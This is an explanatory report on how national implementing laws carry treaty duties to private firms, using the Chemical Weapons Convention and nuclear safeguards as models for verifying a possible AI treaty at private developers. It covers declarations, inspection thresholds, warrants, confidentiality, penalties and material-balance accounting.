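# National Implementing Legislation and the Verification of AI Treaties at Private Developers

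## How a treaty between states comes to bind a private company

Implementing legislation is the national law a state uses to carry out a treaty within its territory and bind companies and individuals to it. Treaties that control dangerous technology usually depend on such laws, because a treaty creates duties for states, while much of the activity it covers takes place in private plants and laboratories. National laws apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and which 193 states have joined, to chemical manufacturers. Similar laws apply nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep nuclear material in peaceful use, to the operators of reactors and fuel plants. A treaty on the development of artificial intelligence would also need a way to bind private developers. The evidence of how a developer trained a large model, and on what computers, is in company records and data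 centres, and no international body has a right to see it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, already faces this gap. Its March 2026 report on AI and the Convention noted that AI tools are changing chemical research and could make harmful chemicals easier to design. The OPCW would like AI companies to work with it, but Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that it cannot make a private company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for outside review, disclose the results of red-teaming (attacking its own model to find out what harm it could do), or consult the OPCW before releasing a new model. Meanwhile, the AI company Anthropic has advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and OpenAI reportedly posted a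 very similar job. Sofi likens the work to that of a treaty body's verification officers, except that the companies' employees answer to a board and a chief executive.

Sofi treats this as a gap in AI governance, and it is one, but the OPCW deals with governments and has no direct power over chemical companies either. A chemical manufacturer in Ohio files its declarations and lets inspectors in because Congress passed a statute requiring it to. If the manufacturer refused, the OPCW could complain only to the US government. A company obeys the law of the place where it operates because that place has courts and police, which a treaty body lacks. The AI company in San Francisco differs from the Ohio manufacturer in that no treaty duty covers the development of its models, and no national law passes such a duty on to it.

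The parties to a treaty are states rather than governments. According to CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025), a briefing on the Biological Weapons Convention, this means that the obligations survive a change of government, as they did in Syria in 2024, and that they cover everything that happens inside the state, including work in which the government has no part. A government therefore cannot excuse a violation by saying that the laboratory was private.

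Some treaties, called self-executing, become enforceable law inside a country as soon as the country ratifies them. A non-self-executing treaty commits the state to other states, but its courts cannot enforce it until the legislature passes a law. This distinction was central to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder, and the police had never told him of his right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations to have Mexico's consulate informed of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed him and 50 other Mexicans a fresh review of their cases, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to carry out the ruling. Although nobody disputed that the United States had an international obligation, the Supreme Court held that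 neither the ruling nor the president's memorandum bound the Texas courts, because the treaties behind the ruling did not make it enforceable at home, Congress had passed no law to do so, and the president could not make it enforceable alone. Six years later, in *Bond v. United States*, the Court treated the Chemical Weapons Convention as non-self-executing too. If an AI treaty were of the same kind, a president who intended to comply with it could not rely on the treaty alone to order a developer to open its data centres.

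### The chain from treaty to company

Seven links connect the treaty to the company, and somebody can lie or fail at each of them.

1. Treaty duty. The parties promise one another to act at home. In the chemical case the promise stands in the OPCW's *Article VII*, under which each party must prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing anything that the Convention forbids to the state itself, and must back the prohibition with criminal law. Here the negotiators can fail, since whatever they leave out, no later link is likely to put back. The chemical text has one omission that would matter for AI. Each party must extend its criminal law to acts that its citizens commit abroad, but the clause covers only natural persons, so it does not reach a company's conduct overseas. An AI treaty with the same wording would leave a developer's foreign data centres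 to the law of whichever country hosts them, and that country may not have joined.

2. National law. The legislature turns the promise into duties for companies, and it may do this late, badly or never. In early 2003, nearly six years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, only 42 parties (28%) had laws covering all the key areas, according to Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*. By August 2025, the OPCW (2025) reports, 166 of the 193 parties had told it of an implementing law and 130 had laws covering all of what it calls the initial measures. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, and both rest largely on what states report about themselves. Even so, about a third of the parties still cannot show a full law after 28 years. Bad faith need not come into it: CBW Events mentions the difficulty of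 finding parliamentary time. A legislature can also take back what it gave, and in the United States a later statute overrides a treaty provision that conflicts with it.

3. National authority. This is the government office that collects companies' declarations, deals with the treaty body and accompanies its inspectors. India's implementing law, as Indian Kanoon, a legal database, reproduces it, comes with an explanation of why the country needed one: somebody had to gather data continuously, and on deadline, from industrial units "scattered all over the country". The same office makes India's declarations and negotiates the agreements that govern inspections at particular plants. Such an office can lack staff, or expertise, or simply a list of the companies it ought to be watching. CBW Events recalls that past smuggling networks for weapons technology included companies whose own governments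 did not know what they were doing. Officials may also know perfectly well and look away.

4. Company declaration. The company files a report with its own government. An OPCW checklist for legislators specifies that national law must make this reporting mandatory, and leaves details such as the quantities that trigger it to regulations. The company can file false figures, describe an activity as something else, or not file at all. It can also arrange its work to stay just under the trigger, which may be legal.

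5. State declaration. The government builds its own report to the treaty body out of the company declarations. It can pass on a company's lie without knowing it. It can also receive a true figure from the company and then alter it or leave it out, and the treaty body, which never saw the original, has only the government's version.

6. Inspection. The treaty body sends people to compare the declaration with the site. They need national law even for this, because a company may otherwise refuse them at the gate; Sims lists among the purposes of implementing legislation that it settles inspectors' access, privileges and immunities before they arrive. The company can hide things, the government can stall the visit or warn the company, and the inspectors can look straight at the evidence and miss it. Visits do some good even when they find nothing. CBW Events gives as one argument for routine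 visits that governments keep their data accurate and up to date when they expect somebody to check it.

7. Penalty. A company that lies faces fines, or its managers face prison, but only if its own government prosecutes. Some governments could not have done so even if they wished: of 86 parties that answered an OPCW questionnaire in the Convention's early years, 11 had no law to enforce any of its central prohibitions. For a state that lies there is no prosecutor. The Supreme Court in *Medellin*, repeating a judgment of 1884, described a treaty as ordinarily depending on "the interest and the honor of the governments" that joined it.

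A penalty that applies only to private persons misses officials who help a company conceal something. Campaigners in the United Kingdom saw this problem when the government consulted on its chemical weapons bill in 1995, and they won a clause, now section 37 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, that applies the Act to public servants as well. Sims, one of the campaigners, notes that Australia and Canada had already written similar clauses, and argues that every state party's law should cover soldiers, government scientists and the politicians who instruct them. Such a clause is worth having, but the state whose officials helped with the concealment still decides whether to prosecute.

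### Correct and complete

A declaration should be what nuclear safeguards call correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that belongs in it.

Suppose an AI treaty required states to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run is one continuous computation that produces or substantially changes a model, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. If a developer accurately declares a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a named data centre but omits a second run of the same size that it carried out on rented computers, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

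A state's declaration can have the same flaw even when no company has filed a false declaration. If the national authority does not know about a developer and that developer never files, the state's declaration will be incomplete, even if every company declaration it is built from is correct and complete.

The completeness of a declaration is much harder to check than its correctness. An inspector can test correctness by comparing the declaration with the site. A missing item has no entry to check, so somebody has to notice a sign of the activity itself, such as a building that draws too much electricity, a chip order that doesn't match any known data centre, or an employee who discloses it.

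### Two questions of truthfulness

An outsider who knows whether the company is truthful to its government still knows little about whether the government is truthful to the other parties to the treaty, and vice versa.

Most provisions in implementing legislation address the case where a company deceives an honest government, which then submits a false declaration in good faith. The government has every reason to want the truth, and to find it, it can demand documents, send auditors, protect whistleblowers and bring charges.

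If the company files the true figure but the government removes it before reporting to the treaty body, the powers in the national law don't help, because the government holds them. The other parties to the treaty must rely on the treaty body's inspectors and on whatever they can find out themselves. The true figure still exists in the company's files and in its staff's memory, so an inspector who sees the company's own records may catch the difference. If the company and the government lie together, the other parties mostly lose this advantage too.

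A government may also prefer not to know whether its companies' reports are true. It forwards whatever they send without auditing them, and adds no lies of its own. If a report is false, the government's declaration may look the same as one from a government that the company deceived, or from one that helped the company cheat. A treaty can hold the state responsible in all three cases, but the other parties will want to respond differently to a deceived government than to a complicit one, and they can't distinguish the two from the false declaration alone.

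### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

Private companies build most of the leading AI models, and no treaty in force provides for verifying how they do it, though such treaties have been proposed. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that most of what developers do about risk is voluntary. The European Union and California now require developers to publish risk frameworks, and New York will add similar duties in 2027, but these laws do not implement any treaty obligation.

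Companies do not always keep voluntary promises. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before its models crossed certain capability thresholds. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sofi argues that this supports external rules that apply to every company. It also supports a treaty, since some competitors are in other countries and a national law may not reach them.

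The closest thing to an AI treaty is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It commits its parties to keep AI systems consistent with those values, but lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. It has no international inspectors and relies on states' own reports and domestic oversight bodies.

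The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026, but the entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the three required member-state ratifications are still outstanding.

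The Union's ratification illustrates the first two links of the chain. The Union declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its existing AI Act. Norway, which has signed but not ratified, declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies but named no law. Ukraine, also only a signatory, promised "other appropriate measures". The three declarations rest on the same treaty duty but would place rather different obligations on a company. The Union's declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them, but does not mention training them.

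## Chemical weapons: how the law makes companies declare and admits inspectors

The European Union's declaration under the AI convention relies on an existing EU law to set companies' duties. The Chemical Weapons Convention specifies far more of the detail itself, in places down to the kilogram. To see how its rules work over a year, suppose a company in Ohio blends 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol into its printing ink annually. Thiodiglycol is a common industrial solvent, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, meaning a chemical that can be used to make it.

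Article VI of the Convention requires each party to ensure that toxic chemicals on its territory are used only for permitted purposes. The party must send the OPCW a first declaration within 30 days of joining and new ones every year, and it must give inspectors access. Besides the criminal law described above, Article VII requires each party to set up a national authority and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed. Article VI also gives companies some limited protection, because parties keep the right to make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes and inspectors must avoid "undue intrusion" into such work. Much of the American statute discussed below in effect sets out what Congress considers undue.

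### What the plant has to declare

The Convention sorts the most important chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, blister agents such as mustard gas, and a few other poisons with hardly any peaceful use. The Convention's Verification Annex (Federation of American Scientists, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*) lets a party keep them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A whole country may hold at most one tonne, according to the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Britain also requires a licence to produce, possess or use these chemicals. Eleven organisations received one in 2025, and only two of them were allowed to produce the chemicals.

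Schedule 2 covers chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that have some industrial use but could serve as weapons or precursors. Schedule 3 covers substances such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which industry often makes in bulk. Under both schedules, a company's duties depend on quantity.

| Chemicals | Example | A plant must declare above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
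| Schedule 2, part A, others | amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 amounts cover producing, processing and consuming a chemical, while the Schedule 3 amounts cover production only. Discrete organic chemicals, a wide class that includes most carbon compounds, fall outside the schedules, but sites that make more than 200 tonnes of them a year must also declare. The threshold is 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The Convention includes these chemicals because a plant that can make a pesticide may also be able to make chemical weapons.

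The Ohio plant uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is above the thresholds for both declaration and routine inspection. A plant that used five tonnes would have to declare them but would get no routine inspection, so the OPCW would have only the company's declaration, forwarded by the government.

A dishonest company could exploit this, because whether it is inspected depends on the figures it reports. If the Ohio company reported nine tonnes instead of 12, no routine inspection would uncover the other three. It would have to keep underreporting for some time, since the test in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* covers each of the previous three calendar years as well as the coming one, and a single year honestly reported above ten tonnes would keep the plant open to inspection. Other states' trade figures might also expose the company if the chemical had crossed a border,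 but nothing would look wrong within the declaration system itself. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if it set one compute threshold for declaring a training run and a higher one for inspecting it.

The annex also seems to count these amounts plant by plant. If so, a company could spread its work over several plants and stay below the threshold at each, much as a developer might split one large training run into several smaller ones.

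### Two forms a year

The United States must tell the OPCW what its Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants expect to do at least 60 days before the calendar year begins, or by early November. For Schedule 1 facilities, the deadline is 90 days before the year begins. If the Ohio company takes on an extra order in June that needs more thiodiglycol, the government must declare the added activity at least five days before it starts. Within 90 days after the year ends, the government must also declare what the plants actually did.

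These deadlines apply to the government, so the company has to file earlier. Britain, for example, sent its account of 2024 to the OPCW on 18 March 2025, about two weeks before the deadline, and its forecast of Schedule 2 and 3 activity for 2026 on 23 September 2025, nearly six weeks early.

For each plant, the company must enter on the form the owner, the address including the building number, the main activities, whether the equipment is used only for the declared chemical or also for other purposes, and the production capacity for that chemical. It must also report how much of the chemical the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported last year, and how much it expects to produce, process or consume next year and in which periods. Finally, it must state the purpose, including the type of buyer for domestic sales and the destination countries for exports.

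An inspector can do more with both a forecast and an account than with either alone. If a plant forecast 12 tonnes and is on course for 20 by the summer, the inspector can ask it to explain the difference while the chemical may still be in the tanks.

### From the company's form to the state's declaration

In the United States, the duty to file comes from the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. Under the Act, the government must write regulations requiring anyone in the country who produces, processes, consumes, imports or exports a chemical covered by the Convention to keep records, give access to them and file reports. The State Department is the national authority, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects the forms.

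The company's figures then reach the OPCW in two forms. A declared facility's own information is sent on under the plant's name, as the *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* explains. The government also combines the company's figures with those of other companies, because each party must report national totals for every Schedule 2 chemical. These totals break down imports and exports by country but don't name the companies.

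The British figures show how many companies the OPCW knows only as part of a total. Britain's national authority deals with about 350 organisations a year through a secure online database and forwards declarations through the OPCW's encrypted exchange. In 2025, nine organisations filed a declaration of past activity for Schedule 2 chemicals, none did for Schedule 3 and 66 did for discrete organic chemicals. The national totals included smaller amounts from 253 organisations. Britain sets no minimum for these amounts, so even a company handling very little has to report. If an official altered one company's contribution to a total, the OPCW would have no company figure to compare it with.

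Governments also differ in how much they know beyond what they report to the OPCW. The US Act limits the reports the government may demand to the minimum the OPCW needs, and directs agencies not to ask for the same information twice. This reduces companies' paperwork but leaves officials with little extra information to check declarations against. India's law makes its national authority responsible for checking declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, according to the text at Indian Kanoon.

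The other parties see less than the OPCW does. On request, they can get a list of declared Schedule 2 sites with each site's owner, address, main activities and chemicals, but not tonnages or production capacities. A government that distrusts the United States can therefore find out that the Ohio plant handles thiodiglycol, but has to rely on the OPCW to check the figure of 12 tonnes.

### The inspectors arrive

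Inspectors first visit a newly declared Schedule 2 plant above the inspection threshold within a year of its declaration. During the visit they assess the plant's risk based on how toxic its chemicals and products are, how much it stores, what it could produce, and how easily someone could convert it. That risk determines how often they return, up to two routine inspections a year, on dates chosen so that the company cannot predict them. For Schedule 3 and discrete organic chemicals, the OPCW instead picks sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site.

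The first visit also produces a draft facility agreement, which governs later inspections at that site. The parties to it are the OPCW and the government, not the company, so Congress gave American owners a part in the process. The government must notify the owner before work on the agreement starts, and the owner may help prepare for the negotiation and, as far as practicable, observe it. Under the US Act, each agreement must list the areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples that inspectors may examine, and those they may not. The annex lets the government and the OPCW decide together that a Schedule 2 plant needs no agreement, and the Act gives the government's side of that decision to the owner.

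The OPCW must notify the US government at least 48 hours before its team reaches the plant. The government must give the owner written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that, stating the type of inspection, why the OPCW selected the site, when the visit starts and who is coming. The Ohio company therefore has about 42 hours to prepare. It would struggle to clean every trace of an undeclared chemical out of its pipes in that time, whereas an AI developer could delete incriminating training logs much faster.

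An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team. Congress barred employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from joining, presumably so that companies need not fear that admitting treaty inspectors will lead to fines for unrelated violations. The Defense Department may help a private plant prepare for an inspection, and the national authority pays for this help if the firm is small.

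The inspectors have up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to more. They check that the plant isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, that its declared quantities are right, and that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol. They may look at delivery areas, feed lines, the outside of the reaction vessels, storage, control equipment and waste handling. They can also ask for records and take samples.

Much of the inspection consists of checking whether the company's figures add up. Suppose the delivery records show that 14 tonnes of thiodiglycol arrived during the year, the company declared using 12, and the storage tank holds one tonne more than it did in January. One tonne is missing. The waste records may account for it, but if they don't, the inspectors have found a problem that the declaration alone would not have revealed. Inspectors also take samples to look for scheduled chemicals that the company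 left out of its declaration, but they can do this only at sites they already know about.

Unless the Convention requires it, an inspection under the US Act may not extend to financial, pricing, personnel, patent, research, or sales and marketing data (other than shipment data, which inspectors need for the arithmetic above). These limits do little to hinder inspection of a chemical plant, because the evidence is in the tanks, pipes and delivery notes. At an AI developer, excluding research data could remove most of the evidence, since logs of training runs, experimental results and records of how a model changed are all research data in the ordinary sense. A legislature that copied the list into an AI law would need to make an exception for research data, as Congress did for shipment data.

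Judging by British figures, how often the Ohio company would be inspected probably depends heavily on the chemical. The UK had five routine inspections in 2025. Two were at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, and three were at industrial sites making discrete organic chemicals, which 66 organisations had declared. At that rate, a company making these chemicals would be inspected about once in two decades, though there were six visits in 2024. Schedule 2 sites had three visits in 2024 and none in 2025. The department reports that the OPCW praised every site for its cooperation and left no issue unresolved.

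### When the owner refuses

Before any inspection, the US government must ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". A facility agreement cannot take this right away. The Act also forbids the government to require anyone to waive a constitutional right related to inspections as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. A similar clause would matter for AI because several leading developers sell to the government, and requiring consent in their contracts might otherwise seem the easiest way to get inspectors access.

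A refusal sends the government to a judge, and what it has to prove there depends on the kind of inspection.

For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant, which doesn't require any suspicion of wrongdoing. The government files a sworn statement that the Convention is in force, that the plant must report and is open to routine inspection, that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure, and that the visit will stay within the limits on time and number. The judge must then issue the warrant promptly. The hearing normally takes place without the company. If the Ohio plant refused an inspection, it would therefore only delay the inspectors a little, unless the OPCW or the government had made a procedural mistake.

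In a challenge inspection, another party accuses the United States of a violation and asks to visit a particular place. The government needs a criminal search warrant for this, so it must show probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law and describe precisely what it will search and seize. This standard comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects companies as well as people against unreasonable searches.

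Suppose another party to the treaty believes that the Ohio company runs a second, undeclared workshop. Its evidence may be a satellite image and an informant's report. To persuade an American judge, that party would have to share this evidence with the American government. The Act also requires that the notice to the owner of the premises include all appropriate evidence or reasons from the accusing state. A government with a good informant may therefore prefer not to request an inspection. If it does request one and the evidence falls short of probable cause, the owner can lawfully keep the inspectors out.

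The United States would not necessarily be in breach of the Convention in that case, because the Verification Annex obliges a party facing a challenge inspection to give the greatest degree of access it can, taking account of its constitutional duties on property and searches. The negotiators foresaw the conflict and let each party's constitution set the limit. Two parties with the same treaty duty can therefore offer quite different access, and a country without strong protection against searches may, at least on paper, be easier to inspect than one with it. This is untested, because no party has ever requested a challenge inspection.

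A second difficulty is that only the government can apply for the warrant. Neither the accusing state nor the OPCW has a right under the Act to appear before the judge, so officials who don't want an inspection can prevent it by making a weak case. The president can also refuse an inspection on national security grounds, under one of several exceptions that Congress made for the United States. The warrant procedure therefore works well against a reluctant company when the government wants the inspection, but it gives other countries very little protection if the government opposes it.

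### Paying for leaked secrets

The ink company's formula may be worth more to it than the plant, and some of the inspectors come from countries with competing firms. To protect such secrets, Congress exempted the company's confidential information from freedom-of-information requests, though the government may still give it to the OPCW, congressional committees and law enforcement. A US official who knowingly leaks it faces up to five years in prison, and the Act extends the same provisions to the OPCW's staff.

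If a secret leaks anyway, the company can sue the United States for compensation, even where an international inspector was at fault. It must give a year's notice, during which the government tries to obtain redress through diplomacy. The company must then make an initial case that an inspector or other OPCW official, acting under the Convention, took or revealed the information without permission. If the court finds that it has, the government must disprove the claim. The court considers how valuable the information was, whether others could already get it, and whether the same technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. The last factor helps the company, which will rarely be able to detect the leak itself and may only see a rival's product a year or two later.

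The government may try to get its money back. It must sanction, for at least ten years, any foreign inspector whose actions made it liable and anyone who knowingly helped leak the information. If a foreign government was involved, sanctions on that country last at least five years, although the president can waive them. The Act also denies visas to the spouses and minor children of those responsible.

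These provisions gave the chemical industry's secrets more protection than most secrets get, and they probably made it easier for companies to accept inspection. Applied to AI, they could become very expensive. If an inspector carelessly leaked a frontier model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, the leak might cost the owner billions of dollars, and under a clause like this one the taxpayer would be liable.

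### What a company risks by staying silent or by lying

The Convention requires penal laws but doesn't specify the kind of penalty, and the OPCW accepts either criminal or administrative sanctions. The US Act uses both. Wilfully keeping inspectors out, disrupting their work or delaying it carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each day this continues counts as a new violation. The maximum is $5,000 for wilfully failing to keep records, file a report or give access to records. Anyone who knowingly does any of these things can also go to prison for up to a year.

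Inflation adjustments have since raised the two amounts to $48,119 and $9,624, according to *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements* in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, as of August 2026. In April, BIS's *Enforcement*, the Commerce Department's own rules, still listed the 1998 figures.

Even at the new rate, a company that kept inspectors out for a whole year would owe at most about $17.6 million. A large chemical firm or a leading AI developer could pay that, though a small ink maker could not. The government can also ask a federal court to order the company to comply. This is a stronger tool because a company that defies the order is in contempt, and the court can keep increasing the sanctions.

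Before a company can be fined, BIS investigates and prepares the charges, and the State Department decides whether to issue them. The company may then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who considers, among other things, the company's ability to pay, its past record and whether it has an internal compliance programme. The company can then take the case to a federal court of appeals.

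All these penalties apply only to violations committed "willfully". A company that forgot to file, or never realised that its solvent was on a schedule, has not committed an offence. This seems fair to the ink maker, but it requires officials to prove what somebody in the company knew. It also leaves the Act with no penalty for ignorance, which is probably the most common cause of incomplete declarations.

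The Act has no separate offence of filing a false report either. Suppose the Ohio company falsely reports nine tonnes, on time and on the right form. A prosecutor might argue that the company failed to file, because the reporting clause requires a report "in accordance with this Act" and a false one does not qualify. The more natural charge is under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, the general federal law against knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government on a matter within its jurisdiction. It carries up to five years in prison.

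Lying on a declaration can bring five times the prison term of failing to submit one. A company with something to hide may be better off submitting nothing than lying, unless its silence is part of a scheme to conceal, which section 1001 also covers. This incentive works against verification, because a missing declaration is harder to detect than a false one. Similarly, an official who leaks a company's secrets faces up to five years in prison, compared with up to one year for a manager who keeps inspectors out.

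Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets the government demand information from anyone by written notice. The Act itself makes it an offence to knowingly give a false or misleading answer, rather than leaving this to a general statute. This may make little difference to a company, since lying is a crime in both countries. The advantage of the British approach is that anyone reading the implementing law, including an official of another treaty party, can see in one place what the state punishes. It is harder to see what the state does in practice. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's annual report to Parliament gives figures for declarations, inspections and licences, but none for prosecutions or fines.

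Both countries reserve their heaviest penalties for offences involving the weapons themselves. In the United States, making or possessing a chemical weapon can bring any term of imprisonment, and life imprisonment or the death penalty if somebody dies as a result. Reporting offences carry much lighter penalties. This makes sense for chemicals because the treaty bans the weapons and requires declarations to support the ban. Some proposed AI treaties would mostly require declarations and set few outright prohibitions, so a law implementing one of them would have to treat a failure to declare as a serious offence.

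### How many countries have such laws

The counts given earlier, of 166 parties with an implementing law and 130 with laws covering all the initial measures, don't show whether an inspector could get into a plant. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) defines the initial measures as the minimum for a party that has neither chemical weapons nor a declarable chemical industry. They include definitions, prohibitions, penalties, controls on trade in the listed chemicals and a national authority, but not powers of inspection, so a party can be among the 130 without any law that admits OPCW inspectors.

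As of 31 July 2025, 118 parties reported laws that fully secure access for inspectors and 12 reported laws that partly do, up from 95 and two in 2013. Some of the remaining 63 parties have no plants that need inspecting. Others have such plants but have not yet reported any of the extra laws they need. For protecting confidential information, 127 parties reported full rules.

Twenty-seven parties had either told the OPCW that they had no implementing law or told it nothing. Twenty-five of these had at some point mentioned a draft, but some drafts had been stuck for years. Only nine of the 27 answered the OPCW's request for an update in 2025.

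These counts, too, are self-reported, so they are best read as the number of countries that say they have a law. In 2025, 136 parties replied, and the OPCW generally kept the previous entry for the rest. It checks answers where it can and asks for clarification when they contradict earlier ones, and 159 parties have sent it the text of at least some of their laws. But several governments admitted that they had no full overview of their own legislation, so they may have given wrong answers in good faith.

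A law can also fall out of date. In November 2019 the parties changed Schedule 1, adding Novichok-type nerve agents among other things, and the change took effect for every party on 7 June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties had put the change into national law and 12 more were working on it. The other 99 had either not made the change or not told the OPCW that they had. One reason is the way legislatures write these laws. A statute that refers to the treaty's own list may need no amendment when the list changes, but a statute that copies the list does. The US Act's definitions print the schedules as they stood in 1998, but its duty to report covers any "chemical substance that is subject to the Convention", so that duty can follow the treaty without another vote in Congress. An AI treaty's compute thresholds would probably need changing more often than a list of nerve agents does.

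## Nuclear safeguards: how operators' records become a state's declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, mainly by checking that the amounts add up. The similar check on thiodiglycol at the Ohio plant is only one task among several. For nuclear material, the national government has to do most of this accounting before the IAEA does its own.

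The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a model text known as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 7 of the model requires the state to run its own system to account for and control nuclear material. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings, partly through its own measurements, and must take the system's quality into account. The IAEA could hardly keep these records itself, since a busy plant may move material every day and in 2024 the agency carried out just over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 sites, an average of fewer than three per site.

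The agreements reach further than the criminal clause of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which leaves a company's conduct abroad to other countries. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), they cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". Similar wording in an AI treaty would cover a data centre that a government runs abroad. Negotiators would have to define "control" to settle whether it would also cover one that a private developer rents abroad. Many states with almost no nuclear material have signed a protocol that suspends most of the detailed procedures, but they must still have a working accounting system.

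### One plant's books

At a plant that mixes plutonium into reactor fuel, staff stop work once a year and measure everything on the premises. The rest of the year, they record what comes in and goes out.

| | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, as measured | 100 kg |
| Received during the year | 60 kg |
| Shipped during the year | 55 kg |
| Closing stock according to the books | 105 kg |
| Closing stock, as measured | 102 kg |
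| Material unaccounted for | 3 kg |

The last line is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the measured closing stock. It is rarely zero, even when the operator is honest, because plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and measurements are imprecise. The question is whether three kilograms is more than these causes would explain.

Suppose each stocktaking is typically off by 1 kg, and the year's receipts and shipments by 0.5 kg each. If these errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(1² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.6 kg. The gap of 3 kg is 1.9 times that. Even if the operator had diverted nothing, measurement error would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 6% of years. An inspector would ask questions about the gap but couldn't accuse anyone on the strength of it.

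If the plant loses another 3 kg in each of the next two years, the total is 9 kg, which is more than the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The combined error grows much more slowly than the total, because each year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock, so the stocktaking errors in between cancel out. Over three years it is √(1² + 3 × 0.5² + 3 × 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.9 kg, and 9 kg is 4.8 times that. Chance would produce such a gap less than once in half a million cases if the measurement errors were independent. But a badly calibrated scale errs in the same direction every time, so its errors are not independent and could easily produce the gap. The inspector can conclude from the calculation that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is theft or a faulty scale.

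A dishonest operator would falsify its records so that no gap appeared. If its managers had removed 3 kg, they could record the measured closing stock as 105 kg, and the balance would be zero. IAEA inspectors check for this by measuring a sample of the items themselves and comparing their results with the operator's. The managers could instead report shipments of 58 kg rather than 55 kg, but then the customer's records would show 3 kg less than the plant's. If the customer is in the same country, a government that wanted to hide the theft could have both companies falsify their books, and the IAEA would have to rely on its own measurements, cameras and seals.

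The IAEA routinely evaluates such balances at every plant that handles material in bulk, such as powders or liquids, and holds or processes more than one significant quantity, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

A data centre could keep a similar balance. For example, 10,000 accelerators (chips specialised for AI) provide 7.2 million chip-hours of computing in a 30-day month, and the developer would have to report how it used them. The method would be weaker because inspectors can weigh plutonium at the end of the year but could not directly measure past computing. They could count the chips, but would have to take the hours from logs or from meters installed beforehand.

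### From the plant to the IAEA

The operator reports to the national authority, which reports to the IAEA. Under the model agreement, the authority must report changes in a plant's stock within 30 days after the end of the month in which they occurred, and the result of a stocktaking within 30 days after the plant carried it out. By the end of June 2025, 127 states were using an IAEA web portal for such reports.

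The reports list each accounting area separately, and an area is usually a plant or part of one. The national totals in the chemical system, by contrast, don't show individual companies' figures. IAEA inspectors have a right to examine the fuel plant's own records, which should match the figure reported for it. An official who altered that figure would therefore need the plant's help to make the records match.

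### What the national law has to contain

The model agreement specifies what the state must achieve and leaves the legislation to the state. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) includes a model regulation of 29 articles for governments that want a template. It has no legal force, and the IAEA expects countries to differ.

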